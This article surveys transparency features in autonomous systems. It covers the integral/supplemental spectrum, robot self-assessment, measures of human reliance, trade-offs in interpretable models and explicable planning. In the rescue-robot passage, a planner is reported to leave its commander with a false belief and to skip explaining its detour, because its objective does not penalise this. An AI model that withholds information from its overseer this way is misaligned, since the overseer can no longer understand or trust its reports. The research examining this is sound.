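# Integral and supplemental transparency features in autonomous systems: what they cost in performance and what they gain in trust and task outcomes

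## What makes a transparency feature integral or supplemental?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes its own decisions as it carries out a task for someone. Examples include delivery robots, driverless cars and programs that sort loan applications. The agent is the part that makes the decisions, and the user is the person who delegates the task to the agent, supervises it or works beside it. Users rarely see how an agent reaches a decision, so designers give agents transparency features that help users judge what the agent is doing, why, and how far to rely on it.

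A transparency feature is integral if it is part of how the agent makes decisions. For example, a person can read the short decision tree that a vehicle uses to choose its turns, but the tree also determines those turns, and a different planner might choose others. Supplemental features don't change the agent's decisions, such as a gauge that shows the vehicle's confidence in a route it has already chosen.

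The terms "integral" and "supplemental" come from Israelsen and Ahmed's survey of the research literature, *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, which appeared as a preprint in 2017 and in ACM Computing Surveys in 2019. A feature is integral when the agent's core functions depend on it and supplemental when they do not. Israelsen and Ahmed call such features "assurances", meaning any properties or behaviours of an agent that raise or lower a user's trust in it. Assurances include more than transparency features. For example, a robot that never breaks down can gain a user's trust, and one with old tyres can lose it without anyone having planned that effect. The survey covers "soft" assurances, which act on users, and leaves out "hard" ones, the formal evidence that engineers assemble to certify a system.

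### The trust cycle

Israelsen and Ahmed describe a loop in which an assurance shifts the user's trust in the agent. That trust influences decisions such as which tasks to assign, whether to accept a plan or ask for another, and whether to switch the automation off and drive by hand. Those decisions change what the agent does next, which gives the user new evidence about it. Trust here means a psychological state in which someone willingly depends on another party after considering its characteristics, such as competence and integrity. Psychologists and sociologists distinguish many components of trust, but the survey concentrates on beliefs about the agent's competence, its predictability, and whether the situation is normal for the task.

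Designers can measure success in the loop by the trust users report or by what users do, and the survey recommends the latter. Trust has several dimensions and cannot be measured directly. People rate it inconsistently, and two people who behave alike toward a machine may feel different levels of trust. The survey cites an experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise the trust people reported, but their behaviour did not match it. A designer who judged success by reported trust would have counted that feedback as a success. Lee and See (2004) similarly argued in *Trust in Automation* that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it.

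People can rely on automation too much or too little. In 1997, writing about automation in general, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance "misuse" and neglect or underuse "disuse". Misuse leads people to monitor a system badly. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits. According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often occur because designers ignore how rare the alarming condition is when they set the alarm's sensitivity.

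The meaning of a third term, "abuse", has changed. In the 1997 paper, it describes designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the people who will have to work with it, which can in turn promote misuse and disuse. Israelsen and Ahmed use it for the choice to deploy an agent in an unsuitable context. In both senses, much of the damage is done before an operator looks at a screen, so a better screen does little to remedy it. Most transparency features can at best correct misuse and disuse.

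### The seven classes

The survey illustrates each of its classes with the same example. An unmanned ground vehicle leads a small convoy, with an important passenger, through a road network where there is a hostile pursuer. Roadside sensors cover only parts of the network and sometimes give false alarms, so the vehicle has to estimate where the pursuer is. At each step it can go straight, turn left or right, go back, or stay in place. Some routes let it locate the pursuer before it heads for the exit but take much longer, while others lead out quickly but leave the pursuer's position uncertain. A human supervisor watches from a distance without detailed knowledge of how the vehicle works, but can question its actions, set its stance to "aggressive" or "conservative", and pass on information about the pursuer.

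Engineers can build the vehicle's planner as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing actions when the agent knows only the probabilities of its possible situations. Solving the model yields a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every set of probabilities the vehicle might face and maximises its average score for getting out quickly without being caught. In practice, engineers settle for an approximate solution.

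The classes run from the most integral to the most supplemental.

| Class | How the user comes to trust or doubt the agent | In the convoy |
|---|---|---|
| Value alignment | The agent acts on the user's aims, and its conduct is the evidence | The vehicle learned its policy by a method that avoids disasters, and the operator sees it handle danger better than older models did |
| Interpretable models | The user can read the model that makes the decisions | After an unexpected turn, the operator looks up the branch of the decision tree that produced it |
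| Human-like behaviour | The agent moves or communicates in ways familiar between people | The vehicle makes a start toward one road, then takes another, and the supervisor infers that it could not use the first |
| User interaction | The user supplies information or commands that the agent works with | The supervisor reports where the pursuer was last seen |
| Self-assessment | The agent computes and reports the limits of its own ability | Before departure the vehicle reports high confidence in its route solver for this network |
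| Information visualisation | The agent turns its data into a picture of results or likely results | A panel relates uncertainty in the sensors to the outcome of the mission |
| User assessment | The user draws conclusions from raw readings or plain observation | The speedometer reads high while the vehicle stands still, and a trained operator concludes that it is stuck |

Value alignment counts as a transparency feature under the wide definition of assurance, even though it displays and explains nothing. The agent chooses the action *a* that maximises its utility function *U*<sub>A</sub>(*a*, *s*) in situation *s*, while the user's true preferences correspond to another function, *U*<sub>H</sub>(*a*, *s*). When the two functions roughly agree, the agent tends to do what the user wants, and the user finds it predictable without having read anything about it.

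Two pairs of classes in the table are easy to confuse. The first is interpretable models and self-assessment. People can follow an interpretable model directly, whereas a post hoc explanation is produced by a separate process after the decision. Israelsen and Ahmed put post hoc explanations under self-assessment, three classes further down, because they do not necessarily describe the process that made the decision. The second pair is user interaction and user assessment. In user interaction, the agent's algorithms take in what the user contributes, whereas in user assessment the agent does little or no extra work and the user does the interpreting.

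### The removal test

On the survey's spectrum, an assurance is integral if its absence greatly affects how the agent functions, and supplemental if its absence has no effect. To test a particular feature, we can remove it, give the agent the same inputs, and compare its decisions. The feature is supplemental if the agent chooses the same action for every input with or without it, and integral if any action differs. This test is stricter than the survey's definition, which allows for degrees, but we can also measure degree by how often the actions differ. A feature that alters one turn in a thousand is less integral than one that alters half of them.

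*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) reports an experiment with a clearly supplemental feature, a confidence statement that could be removed without changing the robot's policy. For each navigation task, the robot ran 100 simulations of its policy and compared the resulting scores with a threshold. A sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal" then appeared above the participant's map.

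The test is a little harder to apply to the convoy's decision tree, because the screen that displays the tree and the readability of the model are separate features. If the operator loses access to the screen, the vehicle still makes the same turns, which makes the tree look supplemental. To remove the readability, a designer would have to drop the requirement that the model be simple enough to follow and build whatever planner then scored best. That planner may well choose different turns. Anyone applying the test must therefore decide exactly what to remove, and for integral features this is often a design constraint, which no one can switch off in a finished machine.

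The test also shows that a feature's class does not determine whether it is integral or supplemental. The survey's examples of human-like behaviour include robots whose movements convey their goals, and small drones with turn signals and artificial eyes that shift with the direction of flight. A drone can fly the same path with its signal lights off. The examples of self-assessment include image classifiers that use their own uncertainty to choose which pictures to learn from next, which changes their later decisions. Israelsen and Ahmed allow for such differences within a class in a footnote, where they write that each class covers a wide range of the spectrum but a single assurance sits at one point. They add that an agent may have many assurances at different points, and that each needs separate treatment.

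### Dependence is not cost

The spectrum orders features by how far the agent depends on them. Whether a feature lowers the agent's core performance, meaning how well the agent does the task by itself in accuracy, reward, time or cost, is a separate matter. The survey's abstract gives some support to the view that integral features lower performance and supplemental ones do not, since it describes supplemental assurances as having "no direct effect on agent performance". But a feature that changes the agent's decisions can also improve them.

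Learning to avoid danger is the clearest example of an integral feature. The survey describes a method by Zachary Lipton and colleagues in which a learning agent uses a second model, a "danger model", to estimate how likely it is to reach a catastrophe within a few steps. The model is integral because the agent would act differently without it, mostly by running into more catastrophes. Gregory Kahn and colleagues trained a vehicle to estimate its chance of collision and the uncertainty of that estimate, and to treat fast collisions as worse than slow ones. The vehicle visibly slows down when risk is high. Slowing down takes time but prevents crashes, so whether it helps or hurts core performance depends on how heavily crashes are weighted against lost time.

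Interpretable models are more disputed. Israelsen and Ahmed acknowledge that models built around human judgement can perform worse than less interpretable ones, but point to several machine-learning studies in which the interpretable model performed about as well. They see the main drawback as the work of design, because an interpretable model designed for one problem seldom transfers to another.

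Supplemental features can take a lot of computing time. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) describes a ground robot that checks once a second whether its position matches what its internal simulation predicted. When the two diverge too far, the robot simulates ten drives to the goal and reports its confidence of arriving in time. In the simulation experiments, the quick check took about 0.003 seconds and the full assessment about 46 seconds. The route planner used neither result, so the robot kept to its waypoints but spent part of the task computing a report. Faster hardware would reduce the computing time without changing the plan, which suggests that the performance loss comes from computation and not from the quality of the robot's decisions.

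A feature's position on the spectrum from integral to supplemental indicates where to look for its drawbacks. An integral feature can change the agent's choices, so any resulting gain or loss in performance must be attributed to it. A supplemental feature leaves those choices unchanged but uses computing time, screen space and the user's attention.

### Hard cases

An agent can act on the same confidence score that it displays. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, tested such a score in simulation. An agent had to deliver cargo to one of three goals on a 50-by-50 grid, past craters that damaged it and dust zones that disturbed its steering. It estimated its confidence of reaching each goal by simulating the trip, then drove to the goal with the highest confidence. The algorithm also sends its confidence assessments to an operator.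 With 100 attempts per condition, agents that chose by confidence made significantly more deliveries than agents that chose at random. When the obstacles moved partway through the trip, an agent that reassessed its confidence after surprising observations also did better than one that had assessed it only at the start.

One calculation thus supports two features, which the removal test classifies differently. The report is supplemental because the agent would drive to the same goal without it. The rule that selects the goal by confidence is integral, since removing it would send the agent elsewhere. Similarly, if a robot halts when its confidence drops below a threshold, the halting rule is integral and the confidence figure on the screen is supplemental. The experiment also shows an integral feature improving core performance, though only over a weak baseline, random choice, which ignores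 the obstacles. The result does not show how the rule would compare with a planner that accounts for obstacles but reports nothing.

Later work from the same research group, *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes self-assessment from methods that use an agent's monitoring of itself to improve its behaviour. In their approach, machine self-confidence, the agent judges whether its decision process is adequate for a task but does not have to adapt.

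A display that leads the user to intervene raises the opposite difficulty. For a live demonstration in their 2024 paper, Conlon and colleagues placed a cardboard box in the robot's path. The robot stopped, as it was programmed to do whenever its path was blocked, and ran an assessment. The interface then showed "very bad confidence", and the supervisor took the controls, steered around the box and handed control back. The robot reassessed, the display changed to "very good confidence", and the supervisor let it finish the trip alone. The team repeated this ten times with the paper's first author as supervisor, so the demonstration shows that the arrangement works but provides no evidence about ordinary users.

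The display is supplemental, even though the trip might have gone quite differently without it. The robot's planner would have issued the same commands in the same circumstances; only the user's action changed. The removal test holds the user's input fixed because otherwise every display that anybody ever acted on would count as integral. The word "direct" in the survey's abstract matters here because a supplemental feature affects the outcome only through the user, when an assurance changes the user's trust and that trust changes their behaviour. An integral feature also affects the outcome through the agent's own choices. Any benefit from a supplemental feature must therefore appear in joint performance, which is how well the task turns out when agent and user act together.

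A robot that asks for help can look similar, because its user also changes what it does. The survey describes a navigating robot that asks its operator a question whenever the expected value of the answer exceeds the cost of asking. Asking is integral here because the question is one of the robot's own actions and its algorithms use the answer. Without this feature, the robot would proceed on its sensors alone.

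All these cases assume that the feature can be detached from the agent. That assumption is weaker for systems that generate text. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a paper on how such agents account for their own actions, notes that earlier research treated explanations as designed objects whose form an experimenter could vary. It observes that in generative agents "the explanation and the behaviour share a source". If one model produces both the action and the account of it, deleting the account may or may not disturb the action, and finding out requires an experiment on the particular system.

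### Consequences for design

Israelsen and Ahmed draw two practical conclusions from the spectrum. The first is that designers must consider an integral assurance early, whereas they can add a supplemental one much later. This is clearly true of a readable decision model, because replacing the model means replacing the planner, but it is too strong as a general rule. In the delivery simulation, Conlon and colleagues added the confidence-based choice of goal, which is integral, only after training a separate driving policy for each goal with no obstacles present. Adding an integral feature late does require new testing, because earlier performance measurements no longer describe the agent.

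The survey also proposes that supplemental assurances are typically weaker than integral ones, because they depend more on how users interpret them. Designers build integral assurances to make certain effects on users as close to guaranteed as possible, while supplemental ones only encourage proper use. In the extreme case, where users get only raw readings, they must, according to the survey, form a good enough picture of the agent by themselves, have similar ability and experience, not be misled by other sources of information, and avoid common biases, such as giving recent events too much weight. Trained military or factory staff may meet these conditions, but buyers of a mass-market product often will not.

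The claim about strength holds better for the agent's behavior than for the user's. A vehicle that has learned to avoid danger does so whether or not anyone trusts it. But an interpretable model such as a decision tree, like a gauge, influences users only if they read it correctly, and the survey warns that people may misunderstand a complex model or understand only part of it.

Both conclusions come from a literature survey, not from measurement. The survey started with formal studies of trust, moved to research on trust in machines and then to interpretable and explainable models, and ended with computational methods that could serve as assurances even though their inventors had not been thinking of trust. The authors sorted what they found, but they did not test the seven classes on a common task or measure how each affects an agent's performance. An earlier draft, Israelsen (2017), in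 *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, instead sorted the literature by whether the assurance was explicit or implicit and whether the research treated trust formally or informally. Israelsen wrote there that nobody had asked users whether the reviewed methods for making models easier to understand had changed their trust. The published version still lists as an open question whether researchers can show that a specific assurance causes a specific behaviour.

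## How can the cost of a feature be weighed against its benefit?

A designer comparing integral and supplemental features needs at least two scores, one for core performance and one for joint performance. Joint performance usually matters more to people who depend on the result, but core performance is much easier to measure because it requires no human participants. This may be why claims about how much transparency reduces performance so often refer only to core performance.

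Later research supports Israelsen and Ahmed's advice to judge success by what users do, not by the trust they report. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in which people made decisions with advice from AI, and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on the advice when they should. People may rate a system highly because it tends to agree with them, or may have to use a system they distrust.

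Some measures of reliance have a similar weakness. The agreement fraction is the share of decisions in which the user finally agrees with the agent, and the switch fraction is the share in which the user changes an initial answer after seeing the agent's. Neither depends on whether the agent was right. Suppose an agent answers 100 yes-or-no questions, 90 of them correctly, and a user accepts 90 of the answers. The agreement fraction is 90% whichever answers the user rejected, but the final answers are 100% correct if the user rejected the ten wrong ones and 80% correct if the user rejected ten right ones.

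Researchers therefore separate overreliance, which is accepting a wrong decision, from underreliance, which is rejecting a right one. Ten of the 22 experiments also use two measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. "Relative AI reliance" is how often users switched to the agent's answer when their own first answer was wrong and the agent's was right. "Relative self-reliance" is how often users kept their first answer when it was right and the agent's was wrong. Both measures exclude cases where the user and agent agreed from the start, because their agreement could be coincidence rather than reliance. Both also require users to commit to an answer before they see the agent's. This is easy to arrange in a laboratory but harder in practice, since a supervisor watching a convoy seldom writes down a route first.

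Transparency features also take computing time, attention and engineering work, which are measured in different units from accuracy. Combining them with an accuracy score requires first deciding what a second of attention or a week of work is worth.

### The optimisation argument

There is a simple mathematical reason to expect integral features to cost something. Let Π be the set of all policies that the designers could build, and let *J*(π) be the score of policy π on the original task, such as deliveries per hour. A demand for readability leaves a smaller set, Π<sub>R</sub>, from which to choose. Every policy in the smaller set also belongs to the larger one, so

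max *J*(π) over Π<sub>R</sub> ≤ max *J*(π) over Π.

The two sides are equal when one of the best policies happens to be readable.

Designers can also keep the full set and add a transparency term to the objective. The agent then maximises *J*(π) + λ*T*(π), where *T* measures how easily people can follow the agent and the weight λ says how much that matters. The winning policy is still a member of Π, so its score on *J* alone cannot exceed the maximum. A heavier weight cannot help either. Let π<sub>1</sub> be the best policy under weight λ<sub>1</sub> and π<sub>2</sub> the best under a larger weight λ<sub>2</sub>. Each does at least as well as the other under its own weight:

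*J*(π<sub>1</sub>) + λ<sub>1</sub>*T*(π<sub>1</sub>) ≥ *J*(π<sub>2</sub>) + λ<sub>1</sub>*T*(π<sub>2</sub>)

*J*(π<sub>2</sub>) + λ<sub>2</sub>*T*(π<sub>2</sub>) ≥ *J*(π<sub>1</sub>) + λ<sub>2</sub>*T*(π<sub>1</sub>)

Adding the two lines gives *T*(π<sub>2</sub>) ≥ *T*(π<sub>1</sub>), and the first line then gives *J*(π<sub>2</sub>) ≤ *J*(π<sub>1</sub>). As the weight rises, transparency therefore rises or stays level, and the score on the original task falls or stays level.

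A supplemental feature changes neither the set of policies nor the objective, so by this argument it adds computing time but doesn't reduce performance. The argument doesn't establish how large the loss from an integral feature is, and that loss may be zero. It also applies only to the objective the designers wrote down. If that objective omits something users care about, such as near misses, a constraint can lower the official score and still give users more of what they want.

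### Why measured performance can rise anyway

The argument compares the best policies that exist, but training seldom finds them. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, worked out what follows for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. They assume only that someone has judged each model in a class *H* to be readable or not, and they leave interpretability itself undefined. The readable models form a smaller class, *H*<sub>I</sub>. The learning program then chooses the model with the fewest errors on the training examples from whichever class it may use.

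The chosen model's error rate on new cases has two parts. The approximation error is the lowest error rate that any model in the class could achieve. The estimation error is the extra error from failing to pick the best model in the class because the sample is limited. Restricting the choice to *H*<sub>I</sub> cannot lower the approximation error, by the same optimisation argument. But it may lower the estimation error, since a smaller class offers fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the sample. If the estimation error falls by more than the approximation error rises, the readable model makes fewer mistakes on new cases.

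Which effect is larger depends largely on the amount of data. If the training examples far outnumber the capacity of the larger class (roughly, how many examples it can fit whatever their labels), estimation error is small for both classes, and the readable class can be slightly more accurate at best. With a moderate amount of data, restricting the choice to readable models can improve accuracy, but it may not if only the larger class contains a nearly perfect model. Estimation error usually shrinks in proportion to √(*C*/*m*), where *C* is the capacity of the class and *m* the number of examples, but it can shrink in proportion to *C*/*m* when the class contains such a model. Suppose *C*/*m* is 0.01 for the larger class and 0.0025 for the readable one. Ignoring constants, the larger class has an estimation error of 0.01 at the faster rate, while the readable class has 0.05 at the slower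 rate.

Dziugaite and colleagues also give an example in which requiring a readable rule increases computing time. The rules have the form "approve if A, or B, or C", where each letter stands for a list of yes-or-no conditions that must all hold. Under the standard assumption that the complexity classes RP and NP differ, no efficient algorithm can learn such rules and return them in that form. An efficient algorithm does exist if it may instead return one long list of conditions, each built from three of the original ones. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are 64,000 such triples. Every three-part rule has an equivalent in the long form that makes the same decisions, so requiring the short form need not reduce accuracy. If the requirement changed no decisions, it would count as supplemental under the removal test.

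These results show only what can happen. The model also treats readability as a yes-or-no property, although people differ in what they can read. Experiments would be needed to measure the size of the loss for real models.

### Joint accuracy: an invented example

Even where a readable model does lose accuracy, its user may win some back. Let *a* be the probability that the agent's decision is right, *q* the probability that the user corrects a wrong decision, and *f* the probability that the user spoils a right one. Then

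joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*q*.

The first term covers right decisions that the user keeps, and the second covers wrong decisions that the user corrects. With only two options, *f* is the rate of underreliance and 1 − *q* is the rate of overreliance.

The numbers below are invented. Users spoil 3% of right decisions in every row.

| Agent | *a* | *q* | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
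| Opaque agent | 0.90 | 0.2 | 89.3% |
| Same agent with a useful display | 0.90 | 0.4 | 91.3% |
| Readable but weaker agent | 0.87 | 0.6 | 92.2% |

The readable agent is the least accurate of the three by itself but the most accurate with a user. Its three-point loss of core accuracy reduces joint accuracy only slightly because users who catch 60% of errors also catch most of the additional ones. In general, each point of core accuracy adds 1 − *f* − *q* points of joint accuracy. That is 0.77 points for users of the opaque agent and 0.37 for users of the readable one, so the three-point loss reduces joint accuracy by about 1.1 points.

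Whether the readable model is the better choice depends on *q*, the share of errors it actually helps people catch. It beats the opaque agent without a display only if *q* exceeds about 0.38, and the opaque agent with a display only if *q* exceeds about 0.53. Comparing a readable model only with an agent that shows nothing is therefore too easy a test, since adding a display is often an alternative with fewer drawbacks.

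The opaque agent also does slightly worse with its user than the 90% it would score alone, because in every 100 decisions the user corrects 2 errors and overturns 2.7 correct decisions. The user helps overall only when (1 − *a*)*q* is greater than *af*, which becomes harder to achieve as the agent becomes more accurate. The next table varies the opaque agent's accuracy and keeps the other invented numbers the same.

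| Opaque agent alone | Change when the user joins (*q* = 0.2) | Gain from a display that raises *q* to 0.4 | *q* at which a readable agent, 3 points weaker, catches up with the bare opaque one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +1.6 points | 4 points | 0.30 |
| 90% | −0.7 | 2 | 0.38 |
| 95% | −1.9 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 99% | −2.8 | 0.2 | 0.78 |

As the agent's accuracy *a* approaches 1, few errors remain to correct, so the possible gain from a feature that helps users catch them shrinks toward zero. At 99% accuracy, users who caught every error but spoiled 3% of right decisions would lower the result to 97%. Even if they caught every error, they would improve the result only by spoiling less than about 1% of right decisions. Such an agent therefore benefits more from a feature that discourages needless interference.

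The same figures give a rough estimate of when the display is worth reading. With a 90% agent, the display yields one additional right decision in 50, so reading it is worthwhile only if avoiding a mistake is worth more than the effort of 50 readings. With a 99% agent, avoiding a mistake must be worth more than the effort of 500 readings.

### How the formula compares with measured behaviour

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula similar to this one and reports measured rates. It pools ten datasets, with over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, detecting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The AI systems were right 77% of the time. Correct advice contradicted a person's own judgment in 21% of all cases, and people adopted it only 34% of the time. Wrong advice contradicted a person's judgment in 13% of all cases, and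 people rejected it 80% of the time.

In the formula's terms, these averages mean that people wrongly overrode about 18% of the AI's correct decisions and corrected about 45% of its wrong ones. Joint accuracy comes to roughly 73.5%, which is lower than the AI systems scored alone. The calculation combines very different tasks, but it suggests that 3% was an optimistic value for *f*. In several of the datasets, people had answered before they saw the advice, so they may have been less willing to accept it than a supervisor who had not already committed to an answer.

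Berger and colleagues conclude that changing the procedure works better than advising people. In their procedure, a person and an AI system judge each case independently, and a second person decides when they disagree. This beat AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, but required a second person in between a fifth and a half of cases. A transparency feature therefore has to be weighed against other uses of the same human attention.

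The example also assumes that *f* stays constant while *q* rises, which may not be true of real features. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes an experiment in which some participants saw the AI's predicted outcomes alongside its recommendations. In preliminary results, these participants followed more of the correct recommendations (83.8%) but overrode fewer of the incorrect ones (29.1%). The two effects roughly cancelled, so accuracy was similar across the three conditions (65.5% to 66.9%). A designer would have judged the feature helpful by measuring only *f* and harmful by measuring only *q*.

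The formula also assumes that a user either accepts a decision or replaces it with the right one. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) shows how this assumption can fail. Participants chose sepsis treatments from a grid, with fluid volume along one side and doses of blood-pressure drugs along the other. Some chose a plan one square away from the one the AI had mentioned, and how often they did so depended on whether the advice was good or poor. When the advice was poor, choosing a neighbouring treatment helped preserve decision quality. A count of acceptances and overrides would record these choices as rejections, even though the advice had influenced them.

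Even for yes-or-no decisions, the formula makes two simplifications that matter. It treats every mistake as equally bad, although a missed tumour and a false alarm have very different consequences. Designers can correct this by weighting each kind of error by the harm it does and minimising the expected total harm. The formula also treats *q* as a fixed property of the users, but people may catch fewer errors when the agent's errors are rare or look plausible. Designers can therefore only find *q* by running an experiment with the actual agent and users.

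### Doing what the user expects, or explaining

Classifiers make one decision at a time, but a robot's plan has many steps, and a user may object to the whole plan. Tathagata Chakraborti, Sarath Sreedharan, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues handle such objections inside the planner. They distinguish the robot's own model of the task, which includes the layout of the building, the available actions and their costs, from the model that the user believes the robot has. When the two models differ, the robot's best plan can look wasteful or even impossible to the user.

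The robot can respond with explicable planning, in which it looks for a feasible plan as close as possible to what the user expects, even if that plan is worse than its best one. This is an integral feature, because it changes what the robot does. Or the robot can keep its best plan and send the user corrections until the plan looks best in the user's model too. This is supplemental, as long as the robot chooses the plan before considering what to explain.

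Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2019), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations in Human-Aware Planning*, combine the two in a planner called MEGA. It considers only plans that the robot can execute and that the user, once corrected, would regard as the best available. Among these, it minimises

(number of corrections) + α × (plan cost − cost of the robot's best plan).

When α is zero, the planner ignores the robot's extra effort and picks the plan that needs the least explanation. When α is large, the robot follows its own best plan and explains as much as necessary. Plans between these extremes are called balanced plans.

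A textbook, *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* by Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), gives a more general objective, which adds a penalty for surprising the user:

total = α × plan cost + β × communication cost + γ × surprise penalty.

Communication cost ideally includes the user's effort to understand the message as well as the robot's effort to send it. The surprise penalty grows with the gap between the chosen plan and the plan the user would still consider best after the explanation. The weighted objective is the same as in the optimisation argument, with the signs reversed because it uses costs instead of scores. The robot's plan can therefore never have a lower cost than its unconstrained best. The designer uses the three weights to set how much robot effort a message or a puzzled user is equivalent to.

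### The rescue robot

The group's standard example is a robot inside a damaged building. A commander outside follows it on a map that predates the disaster. The commander expects the robot to use a corridor that is impassable, and wrongly believes that fire has closed another passage and that a door is locked. A third passage is full of rubble that the robot could clear.

*Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) assigns costs to a robot's actions and messages. Most actions cost 10 units, going through the door costs 20 and clearing the rubble costs 50. When a message costs 1 unit, the robot takes the open passage, its own best route, and sends two corrections: the expected corridor is impassable, and the other passage is clear. The eight moves and two messages cost 82 units. When a message costs 100 units, the same plan would cost 280, so the robot goes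 through the door instead, which takes 100 units of action and one message, for a total of 200. The two routes cost the same when a message costs 20 units, and above that the door route costs less.

The door route needs less explanation because the commander can watch the door open and needs no message to learn that it was not locked. The robot still has to report the impassable corridor, or the detour would look pointless. It never mentions the open passage, so the door looks like the best route on the commander's map. The commander is satisfied with a plan whose cost is 20 units higher than necessary, and still believes that a usable passage is on fire. This mistake could matter if the commander later sends someone else into the building, but the objective does not penalize it. When the researchers replaced the requirement that the plan look best with a penalty for failing to, the robot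 took the door without sending any message, so the commander was not told why it avoided the corridor.

The example makes it harder to separate integral from supplemental features. A robot that plans first and explains afterwards would take the same route if engineers removed its ability to send messages. A robot that accounts for the burden of messages while it plans might have to give up its best route for one the commander could understand without an explanation. Both robots might send the commander the same message, but the second robot's explanation is part of how it chooses its route.

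Planning this way can take a lot of computing because MEGA searches through possible versions of the user's model and solves a new planning problem for each one. On one test problem about a Mars rover, a faster, approximate version of MEGA took under 2 seconds when the robot's and user's models differed in 2 respects and almost 18 minutes when they differed in 10. Sreedharan and colleagues reduced the computation by treating messages as ordinary actions, so that a standard planner could handle them. Their method solved all 15 problems in a set about elevators, where the older search solved one, but it did slightly worse on another set. Both methods require the robot to know what the user believes. If the robot were wrong about what the commander's map shows, it would make detours that surprise the commander and send messages correcting beliefs the commander never held.

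### What people made of balanced plans

In the 2019 paper's user study, 27 participants played the commander. Each saw 12 maps with a planned route and had to judge whether it was the best possible. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 each time they requested an explanation. The table gives the robot's average costs.

| Plan | Average plan cost | Average number of corrections |
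|---|---|---|
| Robot's best plan, with explanation | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Balanced plan | 8.5 | 1 |
| Explicable plan | 16 | none |

Moving from the robot's best plan to the balanced one avoids 1.5 corrections but adds 3 units of plan cost, or 2 units per correction. Avoiding the last correction adds another 7.5 units. If these averages described a single map, MEGA would choose the explicable plan only for α below about 0.13 and the robot's best plan for α above 0.5. The averages come from different sets of maps, so these thresholds are only indicative, but the last step toward full conformity clearly adds more plan cost per correction.

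Participants asked for explanations much less often when the plan was explicable. They asked about balanced plans roughly as often as about the robot's best plans, as the researchers had predicted, because both look suboptimal on the participant's map. A balanced plan therefore shortens the robot's explanation but does not make users less likely to ask for one. The evidence is thin, since this comparison includes only 13 responses to explicable plans and 12 to balanced ones. Nobody carried out a rescue, so the study cannot show whether any of the three kinds of plan improves joint performance.

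In the 2019 study, participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the plan was already the best one on their own map. This goes against the theory, since *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), a later paper in the same line of research, treats behaviour that fits the user's expectations as needing no further explanation. The researchers attributed these requests to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and to the mental effort of checking a route. Participants also failed to ask in 20 to 25% of the cases where the plan should have looked suboptimal to them. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017) had acknowledged in an earlier version, *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, that their costs covered only the robot's side. MEGA counts the length of an explanation, but not the effort of understanding it or of checking a plan that comes without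 one.

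## What does an agent lose when its decision model must be readable?

Requiring a readable model cannot raise the best score an agent could reach, but we can't tell from the optimisation argument how much it lowers that score. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that the loss is often close to zero. A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow, because it is too complicated or its owner keeps it secret. Later evidence fits Rudin's view fairly well for data in tables and less well for robots. For language models, the loss is still very large.

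### The case for readable models

Rudin starts from the fact that a limited set of data rarely picks out a single best model. Let *L*(*h*) be the error rate of a model *h*, and let *h*\* be the most accurate model available. The models that satisfy

*L*(*h*) ≤ *L*(*h*\*) + ε

for some small tolerance ε, say half a percentage point, form the "Rashomon set". The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same event. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a readable model, and a designer who chooses that model gives up at most ε.

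Rudin's best-known example is predicting whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would be arrested again within two years. COMPAS, a commercial risk score, may draw on more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the formula secret. A program that searches for short lists of rules found one that was about as accurate as COMPAS. The list predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no rearrest for everyone else.

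*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by the statistician David Hand, made long before Rudin's, that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The remaining 10% can still matter. Suppose that guessing is wrong 50% of the time and the best model is wrong 10% of the time. A simple model that achieves 90% of that improvement is wrong 14% of the time, so it makes 40% more mistakes than the best one.

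Rudin's argument is weakest at the word "probably". Rearrest depends on many things that no court record contains, so every model makes many mistakes and many models are equally accurate. Other tasks have much less noise. A good controller for a walking robot can succeed nearly every time, and there may be no simple controller that performs nearly as well.

Even when a readable model exists, people may be unable to find it. Rudin accepts that readable models take more computation and expert work to build. Dziugaite and colleagues' example of hard-to-learn rules shows that the search can be intractable in principle.

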